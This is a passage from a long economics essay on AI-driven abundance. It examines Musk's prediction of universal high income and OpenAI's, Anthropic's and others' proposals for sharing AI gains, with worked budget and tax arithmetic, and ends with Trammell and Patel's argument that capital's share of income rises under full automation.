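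The third step has a gap even if the robots arrive on time. Suppose that out of every $100 people spend, $60 goes to workers at the seller and its suppliers, and $40 goes to the owners of land, machines and companies. With no wages to pay, the price can fall to $40. To reach $10, the owners' $40 has to fall by three-quarters as well. Robots would reduce part of it by making machines cheaper, but land rents wouldn't fall for that reason, and profits fall only where companies compete. A company with the only good robots could keep charging $100 and pocket the difference. Musk has said that Tesla won't be the only maker of humanoid robots (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk Claims Money Won’t Exist in the Future*), which would help lower prices but doesn't settle who owns the robots.

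Musk also treats deflation, a general fall in prices, as though it were the same as abundance, but whether people are richer depends on how much an hour's pay, or a monthly cheque, will buy. His arithmetic is correct, since a tenfold rise in output would cut prices by 90 per cent on average if the amount of money and the speed at which people spend it stayed the same. But if pay also fell by 90 per cent, nobody could buy more than before, and anyone with a mortgage would be in serious trouble, because the debt wouldn't shrink. A central bank could also create enough new money to keep prices steady without making people poorer.

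### What stays expensive

Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* jokingly summarises the idea as everyone affording the good life, "in a penthouse, of course". Robots can put up more buildings, but they can't house everyone on the top floor or next to the same park. Pratyush Rai, who runs an AI company, made this objection to Musk's cheques, arguing that people with high incomes would all compete for the same houses, land and schools.

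Fortune claims more broadly that if everyone has a high income, then no one does. This is true of things people value partly because others lack them, such as a famous address or a front-row seat, but most things, such as washing machines, are just as useful when all the neighbours have them.

Services that people want a human to provide are another exception. A robot might teach the violin well, but some parents would still pay for a human teacher. As people get richer, they usually want more money for an hour of their time, so these services tend to become more expensive relative to goods. Musk's vegetable garden example offers a partial answer, since people who don't need wages may teach for pleasure, though probably not at inconvenient hours.

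Energy and materials are harder to classify. In his TechRadar column *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, Lance Ulanoff objects that neither is unlimited and that AI uses a lot of electricity. But abundance doesn't require unlimited energy, only much more of it, and the physical limit is very high. Musk points out that about half a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth, and people capture very little of that. For the next few decades, energy and material prices will depend less on that limit than on how fast people can build panels, power lines and mines, and on how much of the new supply data centres use.

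### A household budget

To see how much these exceptions matter, suppose a household spends its whole income of $4,000 a month, and manufactured goods become 90 per cent cheaper while all other prices stay the same.

| Monthly spending | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Manufactured goods | $1,000 | $100 |
| Food and energy | $600 | $600 |
| Services from people | $1,000 | $1,000 |
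| Total | $4,000 | $3,100 |

The household can now buy everything it bought before and have $900 left. Its real income, meaning what its money can buy, has risen by at least 29 per cent (4,000 ÷ 3,100). If the goods became free, the figure would be only 33 per cent. The gain is larger if the household wants many more of these goods. If it always spends a quarter of its money on them, it buys ten times as many, and a standard formula puts the gain at 78 per cent (10 to the power 0.25). Either way, this is a welcome rise in living standards, but far from a world without money.

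The family may also lose the gain to its landlord. If every household in town has an extra $900 and no new homes are built, households will bid against one another for the better homes. A 64 per cent rent increase would absorb the whole $900. Musk could then be right that average prices aren't rising, while families still can't afford to live near their work.

### Someone has to pay

This all assumes the household still has its $4,000. If its pay falls by more than 22.5 per cent, it is worse off than before, even with the cheaper goods. If its pay disappears, it can't afford even the $100 for manufactured goods, let alone the rent. The less people have to spend, the less a discount helps them. Loss of pay is therefore the main difficulty, which the reporter at the White House had identified and the history of bank clerks doesn't address.

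Automation can make goods cheaper by cutting employers' wage costs, but those wages are also the income people would have used to buy the goods. John Cassidy's New Yorker essay of January 2026, *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance*, draws on Musk, Amodei, Karl Marx and Keynes to discuss what AI could do to workers and inequality. Musk's forecasts depend both on how much the economy produces, which was mostly Keynes's concern, and on who owns the machines, which was Marx's.

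One hopeful response is that companies will support payments to everyone because they need customers. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) says that heads of AI companies see basic income as a way to maintain both demand and political stability. The argument about demand is weak, because a company that pays a dollar in tax to fund the payments gets back only the part that people spend on its own products. Owners can also buy things themselves, and an economy can keep its robots busy building yachts, rockets and data centres for a few very rich people.

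Someone therefore has to pay for a high income for everyone. In his post, Musk names only the federal government, which would itself need a source of funds. Amodei, by contrast, suggests taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Marinescu thinks unconditional payments could work well, partly because unemployment insurance often excludes young people who have never had a job. She worries that the winners may ask, "Why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*).

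Critics also doubt that a government could afford a universal high income. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that Musk's plan would bankrupt any government that tried it. He is right about today's economy, where paying everyone the average income would take the whole national income. If the economy were ten times larger and the population the same, that payment would take 10 per cent of national income, which is less than rich countries already collect in tax. Sanyal disagrees with Musk mainly because he doesn't expect output to grow that much. Karl Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026) is slightly less critical of Musk's prediction about inflation, calling it possible but "wishful thinking".

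But a payment that seems high in 2026 would be only a tenth of the average income in that richer economy. It would buy plenty of food and clothes, but hardly anyone living on it could outbid a robot owner for a flat in the town centre.

### Why cheapness still helps

The best reply on Musk's behalf is that cheap goods have reached poor people before. Electric light and mobile phones were once luxuries, and much of the world's poorer population now has both, without anyone having to redistribute the fortunes of the people who made them. I think the strongest part of the case is that lower prices also reduce the amount of generosity needed. When a vaccine costs a few dollars, a charity or a poor country's government can give it away.

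The expensive items in the budget can become cheaper too. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, and Musk says China can make about 1,500 gigawatts of them a year. If construction accounts for half the cost of the household's home and robots cut that half by 90 per cent, the rent could fall from $1,400 to $770, and the household's gain would rise from 29 to 62 per cent. If food, energy and services also became 90 per cent cheaper, the household could buy nearly four times as much with the same money. But cheaper housing requires cities to let people build, which voting homeowners often oppose.

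The precedents have one large weakness. Most of the poor people who bought phones and light bulbs paid with money they had earned, and the industrial growth that lowered prices also raised demand for their work. Full automation would lower prices without raising that demand. Vinod Khosla, an investor who shares much of Musk's optimism, accepts that money might not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". American healthcare gives some reason to take his condition seriously. According to Stanciuc, the United States spent $14,775 per person on healthcare in 2024, almost twice the average of comparable countries, yet 26.7 million Americans were uninsured for all of 2025.

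## OpenAI's proposals: taxing capital and paying everyone a share

Musk expects the federal government to pay everyone a high income but doesn't say where it would get the money. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed taxing large companies and land and sharing the proceeds among all American adults. OpenAI published a policy paper on the subject in April 2026, which has more proposals than Altman's essay but fewer figures.

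### The American Equity Fund

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Altman imagined housing, food and education halving in price at the same pace, for much the same reasons as Musk. But he also considered what would happen to wages, and concluded that governments should tax capital instead of labour and make every citizen an owner of capital.

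Under his plan, large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in newly issued shares. Landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, not counting buildings, in cash. An American Equity Fund would pass both on to every citizen over 18. People could use the money as they liked, but they couldn't sell their future payments or borrow against them.

Altman put the value of American companies at $50 trillion and of private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within ten years, and that the tax would make them worth 15 per cent less than otherwise. The tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Altman's figure is about $13,500.

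| Company and land values over ten years | Fall caused by the tax | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 15 per cent | $13,600 |
| Rise by half | 15 per cent | $10,200 |
| Stay the same | 15 per cent | $6,800 |
| Double | One third | $10,700 |
| Stay the same | One third | $5,300 |

Without the doubling, the payment would be half as large. Doubling in ten years takes growth of 7.2 per cent a year, which Altman considered normal for companies but somewhat fast for land.

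His 15 per cent is probably too low. An investor who wants a return of 5 per cent will pay $100 for land that earns $5 a year in rent. If the owner also owes a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of the price, the investor will pay only about $67, because the $5 has to cover 7.5 per cent of the price. Similar reasoning applies to shares, since existing shareholders would lose about 2.5 per cent of their stake every year. A fall of a third, rather than 15 per cent, would cost each adult almost $3,000 a year.

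Even the full $13,500 is not enough to live on. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) notes that $15,000 a year is slightly below the poverty line for a single person. About $8,500 of Altman's payment would arrive as shares. People who needed the money for rent would have to sell their shares, mostly to people with money to spare, so the rich could end up owning them even as the fund kept distributing more.

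The land tax is the most underrated part of the plan. Land would stay expensive even in Musk's world of cheap goods, and the tax captures some of what landlords gain when everyone else gets richer. A couple whose house stands on $200,000 of land would owe $5,000 a year and receive $27,000. But a widow living on a million-dollar plot would owe $25,000 and receive $13,500, and there may be enough voters like her to stop the tax.

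### What OpenAI kept in 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. Its most radical proposal is a public wealth fund. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the starting capital, the fund would invest across the AI economy, and citizens would receive the returns.

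OpenAI has kept Altman's idea that everyone should have a stake in capital. It has added a "robot tax" on companies that save a lot of money by replacing people with machines, according to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* (2026) also mentions safety-net programmes that respond quickly to job losses, and faster construction of the electricity grid. OpenAI seems to have dropped the 2.5 per cent rate, the land tax and the promised sum per adult.

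The 2026 fund would also keep its capital and pay out the returns, whereas Altman's 2021 fund would give away each year whatever it collected that year. Keeping the capital protects the public's stake, because people can't sell their shares, but it means large payments would take a long time to reach. If the fund pays out 4 per cent a year, it needs about $84 trillion to give 250 million adults $13,500 each, and in 2021 Altman valued all American companies and private land at $80 trillion. At the same rate, a fund that starts with $1 trillion could initially pay each adult $160 a year.

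*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a theoretical case for the robot tax, using a model of companies that decide how many jobs to automate. A company that replaces a worker saves the whole wage but loses only a small part of that worker's spending, because most of it went to other companies. Companies therefore automate more than would maximize even their combined profits. In the model, a basic income doesn't correct this, because it leaves the saving from each replaced worker unchanged. A tax on capital income doesn't either, because it takes the same fraction of profit whether or not the company automates. Only a tax on automation itself fully removes the incentive to automate too much.

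The result depends on a serious loss of demand. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell consider a collapse in demand unlikely. A robot tax is also hard to apply. An insurance company that dismisses 500 clerks would owe it, but a new competitor that never hired any would not, because it has replaced nobody.

### Who pays, and when

A basic income can start as soon as a legislature passes it, but it would be expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. The payment would also need regular increases. If average income grew by 10 per cent a year, a fixed payment would fall by more than 60 per cent relative to that income within a decade. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative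 AI* (2026) therefore includes the option of tying the payment to total output or to the stock of capital.

In the model in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025), AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11 per cent of GDP without new taxes. In today's American economy of roughly $30 trillion, that income would total $3.3 trillion, almost exactly what Altman wanted to raise. The threshold depends on how easily machines can replace people at the remaining tasks, so it is better treated as a rough guide than as a forecast.

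Altman has also suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a powerful AI system's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. AI companies would give up capacity they could have sold. Most people would have little use for that much computing and would presumably sell it. The scheme would then be a basic income whose size depends on the price of computing, which has been falling fast.

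elsiejang1's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, as a company's advance commitment to donate a large share of extraordinary profits above a set threshold. Companies should find it easy to sign because they don't expect to reach the threshold soon, but they may never reach it. Suppose a company owes 20 per cent of any profit above 1 per cent of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. The company pays nothing on its first $1.2 trillion of profit. If it makes a profit of $2 trillion, it owes $160 billion, or about $20 for each person on Earth.

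A token tax would raise money much earlier. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the seller would collect. Prices change quickly, and a fixed charge would not change with them. At the April 2025 price of $2.50 per million tokens, a charge of 25 cents per million adds 10 per cent. If the price falls by nine-tenths, the same charge doubles it. A percentage charge avoids that problem but raises less money as AI gets cheaper, unless people use enough more of it to make up the difference. Neither charge would reach companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, and both would tax useful work such as cancer research at the same rate as spam.

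Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposes to pay the public out of AI's gains and calls this an "AI dividend". Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pay people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies, Fortune reported in June 2026. Paying that to 250 million adults would require a stake worth $6.25 trillion, assuming a 4 per cent annual payout. "Dividend" describes only what people receive, so such a plan still needs a tax or a fund to finance it.

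| Scheme | Who pays | When people receive money | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Taxpayers | Soon after a law passes | High cost, and a later government can cut it |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers or AI companies at first, then the fund's investments | Mostly after years of growth | Too little capital, political interference |
| Compute shares | AI companies | Once companies set capacity aside | The value falls with the price of computing |
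| Windfall Clause | Companies that signed | After enormous profits | The threshold is never reached, or signatories back out |
| Token tax | AI companies and their customers | From the first taxed sale, if the state pays it out | Untaxed use in-house, higher prices for useful work |
| AI dividend | Depends on the tax or stake behind it | Once that source produces money | A popular promise without enough revenue |

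A fund that owns AI shares has one advantage over the other schemes for workers whose jobs are at risk. The shares should be worth a lot if AI takes their jobs, and if AI does badly and the shares lose value, the workers will probably still be employed. But a government that needs AI profits to pay its citizens may be reluctant to regulate AI companies.

### Cash or ownership

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare such schemes by how much control people get over capital. People on a basic income have only their votes. A wealth fund can also vote shares on the public's behalf. With "universal basic capital", people own the shares themselves. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving every citizen a switch to turn off some of the machines, which would replace the power workers have when they strike.

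The underlying worry is that a state might stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho find this too fatalistic, since rich countries already support the old and the disabled. But pensioners are a special case, because younger voters expect to become pensioners themselves. The owners of an automated economy would not have that reason to identify with everyone else.

Trammell and Ho argue that many people would save too little if they had to buy shares out of a basic income. They also argue that wide ownership protects even people who own little, because it makes it harder for a few owners to dominate politics. A fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals can.

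The DeepMind Institute's review, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), addresses the same concern. It evaluates eleven policies by their effects on welfare and on people's agency, including their democratic power, as well as by their feasibility and how well they would hold up under different futures. A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title covers 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

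A negative income tax pays people who earn little and shrinks as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no income gets $12,000, someone earning $10,000 gets $7,000, and payments end at $24,000. While most people have jobs, this costs much less than sending everyone $12,000. As jobs disappear, more people qualify for the full amount, and the scheme comes close to a basic income. That makes it a sensible choice for a government that doesn't know whether jobs will disappear. However, it doesn't spread ownership. The recommendation also rests on an evaluation by an automated system of several agents, which is an unusual method.

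### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic (2026) ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it wants the government to start building capital accounts for every American, partly with shares in AI companies. The federal government already opens such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed jobs, and eventually to everyone of working age. At about 10 per cent, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer. If unemployment exceeded all historical peaks, the government might need new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use, together with a basic income or a wealth fund.

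Anthropic isn't ready to recommend specific policies for that last case, which is the one Altman wrote about in 2021. It does say it would pay its fair share and would support rules to slow displacement once unemployment reached the middle level, provided the rules applied to every company.

The accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 in ten years and $2,650 in twenty. To withdraw $13,500 a year at a rate of 4 per cent, someone would need $337,500 in their account. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

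Unemployment may also be the wrong trigger. In the most severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the unemployment rate rises by only 2 percentage points, because most people who lose their jobs stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. The rate would rise from October's 4.1 per cent to about 6 per cent, far below Anthropic's middle level, even though owners of capital receive all of the extra income. Anthropic wants governments to watch labour-force participation and the labour share as well, but unemployment remains its main trigger. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a law could start public purchases of shares once the capital share passes a set level. Such a law would apply in this scenario.

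### Can growth pay for it?

Amodei has written that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity" (quoted in Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). Dynan and colleagues test this claim for the United States. They start from official projections that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056, and add four possible effects of AI.

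If AI makes productivity grow half a percentage point faster each year and everyone's income rises in proportion, GDP ends up 16 per cent higher and debt reaches 136 per cent. If the richest fifth of people get all the extra income, debt reaches 126 per cent, because they pay higher tax rates. Adding temporary job losses leaves the estimate about the same. In the most severe scenario, productivity grows a full point faster and GDP ends up 35 per cent higher, but 6 per cent of workers lose their jobs permanently and debt still reaches 126 per cent.

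The extra growth doesn't help because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate a rate of about 10 per cent on ordinary returns from new investment and 28 per cent on existing assets and unusually high profits. Assuming an even split between the two, they get an average of 19 per cent, which they lower to 15 per cent to allow for evasion. If the extra income in this scenario were taxed at 25.9 per cent, the rate the richest fifth pay on all their income, debt would fall to about 81 per cent of GDP, below its present level.

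In the mildest scenario, debt is 39 points lower than in the official projection, but 30 of those points come from letting public spending grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. Pensions would shrink relative to wages, and budgets for schools and roads would shrink relative to private spending. Congress has usually kept much of this spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. If it did so again, it would have less money left for an AI dividend.

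These scenarios leave most existing wages in place. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, sees a more direct danger in AI displacing workers, because taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of federal revenue. He reports an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over 15 years, with highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers hit hardest. The loss of revenue depends on whether these workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices.

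A simple example shows how high taxes would have to be to replace workers' income after full automation. Suppose workers earn 60 and pay a quarter in tax, while owners earn 40 and pay 15 per cent. The government collects 21. Then machines take over all work, and total income doubles to 200, all of it going to owners. At the old rate the government collects 30, which covers its existing spending but leaves only 9 to replace the 45 that workers used to take home. To cover both in full, it needs 66, or a 33 per cent tax on capital income. Owners would still keep 134, compared with 34 before. If total income rose only to 132, the necessary rate would be 50 per cent. Altman's basic idea is therefore affordable if growth is strong, at tax rates that many workers already pay.

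### Companies that leave

The example assumes that the owners stay in the country and pay the tax. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital reduce saving and investment and that, unless countries act together, these taxes raise less money when capital can move abroad. Altman expected companies to try moving abroad, so he suggested taxing any company that earns enough of its revenue in America, wherever it has its headquarters.

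Public ownership is another answer because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves. Tax avoidance even helps the public as a shareholder, since it is meant to leave more for the owners. But the government has to get the shares before the company leaves, and it gets none in a company that starts abroad.

Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where people use it instead of where the computers are, so sellers couldn't avoid the tax by moving a data centre to another country. A tax on consumption works in a similar way. Land can't move, so it's odd that OpenAI seems to have dropped Altman's proposed land tax, the part of his plan safest from this objection.

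### Everyone outside America

The 250 million adults in Altman's proposal are about 3 per cent of the world's population. An American fund could collect profits that AI companies earn in Kenya or Bangladesh and pay nothing to anyone there, even if AI had taken their jobs. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek says the challenge is most severe in distributing income across the world. Many poorer countries also lack a way to deliver payments. Only 52 per cent of the world's people have any form of social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites.

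Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system. Divided among eight billion people, Altman's $3.4 trillion would come to $425 each, almost half the average yearly income in some of the poorest countries. But American voters would lose nearly all of their $13,500, and it is hard to see why they would agree to that. The Windfall Clause doesn't need their approval, because a company can promise its own profits to anyone. Token taxes let each country tax its own users, which is more realistic than a global fund but raises the least money where people can afford little AI.

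### Whether the companies would accept the law

Some critics doubt that OpenAI means what it proposes. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats the paper as self-promotion by a company that faces growing competition and is preparing to sell shares to the public. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* makes the broader objection that the people affected usually have to win a social contract from the powerful.

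Some evidence supports this suspicion. In October 2025, Fortune reported that a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law was accusing OpenAI of intimidation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores as its first target that year, after he sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Both disputes were about safety rules, so they don't prove that OpenAI would fight a tax. But a company that resists reporting requirements is unlikely to welcome a law that takes 2.5 per cent of its shares every year.

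The companies have made some smaller commitments. OpenAI is funding 14 independent projects to test and challenge its ideas (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). According to Amodei, Anthropic has promised $350 million, including $200 million for research on economic policy. The $350 million is useful for research, but divided equally among American adults it would come to $1.40 each.

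A better reply is that sharing may be in the owners' interest. Dynan and colleagues quote Amodei's warning to billionaires that if they don't support a good version of progressive taxation, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". This is persuasive only while the public has some power, and owners may have less to fear from workers they no longer need. Dynan and colleagues therefore see a danger in waiting until the gains have clearly gone to a few people, who would by then be better able to block a tax. They suggest that the government could start by buying a modest amount of shares and buy more later. Companies could also give shares to a public fund now, before anyone knows how much the shares will be worth.

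## Trammell and Patel: an economy run on capital alone

Buying shares for the public early matters most if people who start late can never catch up. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that latecomers can't catch up under full automation. They assume much of what Amodei hopes for, including AI that works for its owners, fast growth and secure property. They conclude that nearly everything would belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save most.

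The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel disagree with his account of the past, but they think inequality will probably grow this way in the future.

### Hammers and hands

A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as rich people accumulate hammers, each one earns less and the workers who use them become more valuable. This has so far limited how much inequality the accumulation of capital can cause by itself. The limit would no longer hold if capital could produce without workers.

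The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Korinek and colleagues apply to tasks, can also measure how easily machines replace workers. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and companies respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker. Then σ is about 2, to borrow an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. If σ is constant, output is

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

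Here *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Capital's share of income is then *a* × (*K*/*Y*)^ρ and labour's is (1 − *a*) × (*L*/*Y*)^ρ. Dividing the first by the second gives

capital income ÷ labour income = *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^ρ.

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so this ratio rises without limit as capital per worker grows, and the capital share approaches 100 per cent. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the capital share shrinks towards zero. If σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant. The table shows the capital share for an economy where it starts at 40 per cent.

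| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 times as much | 14% | 40% | 57% |
| 100 times as much | 0.7% | 40% | 87% |
| 10,000 times as much | under 0.01% | 40% | 98.5% |

Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. With σ at 2 and 100 times as much capital, the labour share falls from 60 to 13 per cent, but wages are 4.6 times as high. Output is 21 times as high and owners' income 46 times. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) finds that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, but only until the share reaches a certain level. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also finds that the labour share falls to zero under AGI. In its model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, which may or may not be a good wage.

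There is good evidence that σ has been below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, as one would expect if labour is the scarce input. But nobody has observed an economy in which robots can do everything, so the claim about the future rests only on the reasoning that a machine that can do whatever a worker does should be a close substitute for the worker.

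### Whether the share really goes to 100 per cent

Albrecht finds a rising capital share plausible but doubts it would approach 100 per cent. The formula describes what happens if capital grows without limit, but people may stop adding machines long before that. They will stop once the return no longer covers wear and obsolescence plus the compensation savers want for putting off spending.

In the example with σ at 2, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, though never below 40 per cent of its starting level. Suppose the return starts at 12 per cent a year and owners need 8 per cent, 5 to cover wear and 3 to compensate them for waiting. Accumulation then stops when capital per worker is about five times its starting level, and the capital share stops rising at 60 per cent. Accumulation would continue forever only if the return stayed above 8 per cent, but with enough capital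 it would fall below 5. Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return owners need. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, they need about 33 per cent.

Trammell and Patel expect returns in an automated economy to be far higher than today's. If a robot could build one copy of itself a year, the return would be close to 100 per cent, well above Albrecht's 33 per cent. Shortages of land, energy or metals could eventually lower it, but natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and they think that may take a long time to change. Albrecht's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that a capital share of 100 per cent is inevitable or imminent. It offers workers less reassurance, since he accepts that the share could stop at 70 or 80 per cent.

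### Who owns the machines

Capital is distributed much more unequally than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

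Homeowners may not be much better protected. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house does nothing to help make robots or electricity. Much of the value of city land comes from being near other people, which may matter less if nobody commutes. A house in a former commuter town could lose value while a flat in a popular city becomes more expensive, so this concern and the worry that landlords would absorb the gains from Musk's cheap goods could both be right.

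The gap could then keep growing. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything. One earns 10 per cent a year, perhaps because it can buy into private companies, and the other earns 8 per cent. The first fortune is 2.5 times as large as the second after fifty years, and more than six times as large after a century. Saving habits could matter even more. If both families earn 10 per cent, but one spends a tenth of its income and the other spends half, the thriftier family is 6.5 times as rich after fifty years.

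The rich may keep earning higher returns, partly because small investors mostly can't buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. But by June 2026 Trammell was less worried about this. He told Patel that investing in the market as a whole was still fairly easy, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long. That would help people who have something to invest. Someone who starts with nothing today can save part of their wages, but under full automation they might depend on an inheritance, a gift or the state.

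Countries face the same problem. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and know-how that made their workers more productive. That advantage would disappear if machines could run without workers. A country with 1 per cent as much capital per person as the United States would then have roughly 1 per cent of US income per person, even if both became a hundred times richer. Amodei's hope that poor countries will catch up is therefore hard to reconcile with full automation unless those countries own some of the machines. Natural resources such as oil and minerals would help a few countries, but foreigners own some of them, including about half of South Africa's.

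Trammell would advise poor countries to start buying shares in the world's companies now, through national funds or subsidies to their citizens. If returns were very high, even small savings would soon buy a lot. In the same discussion with Patel, Alex Imas thinks this would work well if AI turns out like electricity and most of the gains go to the businesses that use it. It would be much harder if a few AI companies kept the profits.

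### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel return to Piketty's remedy, a progressive tax on capital, which takes a higher percentage from larger fortunes. In the two-family example, a yearly tax of just under 2 per cent on the richer family's capital would stop the gap from growing.

They admit that the tax would be costly. When capital drives growth, anything that discourages saving slows growth permanently. If a tax reduced growth from 10 to 8 per cent a year, the economy after fifty years would be 40 per cent of the size it would have been without the tax.

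Owners could also move their capital abroad much faster than today. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor makes all new investments in the other. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At a 100 per cent return, this would take about seven months. Robot factories wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers, and might operate at sea or in space. A tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore want governments to coordinate the tax, though they expect coordination to become harder.

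A land tax like Altman's avoids both problems, because a country's supply of land is fixed. But it can't raise more than the income from land. Natural resources account for about 5 per cent of total income (more if city land is included), so the tax could pay for a basic income in a very rich economy but couldn't stop the largest fortunes from growing.

Another option is to tax what people spend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, reports an argument by the economist Tom Holden that inequality in consumption is what matters, so there is no need to tax investment. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. They object that ownership and power would still become concentrated in very few hands.

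Albrecht worries instead that a tax on capital would end up falling on workers. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they will respond to the tax by investing less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. In the earlier example, where the capital share stops at 60 per cent, a 25 per cent tax on the return after depreciation would eventually cut wages by about 14 per cent. Even if workers received all the revenue, it would replace only about three-quarters of their lost pay.

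This result rests on the strong assumption that savers will refuse to accept any less. It also applies only while wages matter. Once hardly anyone earns a wage, people have little pay to lose, and those without capital gain from almost any transfer. A tax that could be a mistake in 2030 could be necessary in 2100, so a government would need to know roughly how far automation had gone before setting the rate.

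### Will people pay for people?

A preference for human work might keep the labour share up, just as a preference for human teachers would keep violin lessons expensive in Musk's world. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects people to keep wanting human artists, lovers and podcasters even if robots are technically better. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could reverse the result.

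In his example, a person's satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*), where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But people tire of machine-made goods as these become plentiful, while human services stay scarce. With *L* fixed at 1, workers such as singers and athletes receive 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5, and 99 per cent when *K* is 10.

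Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because machines would also invent new things for people to want. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People bought cars and smartphones instead. Human services also take up the customer's time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. And a few very rich people who never tire of accumulating capital could keep the capital share high by themselves.

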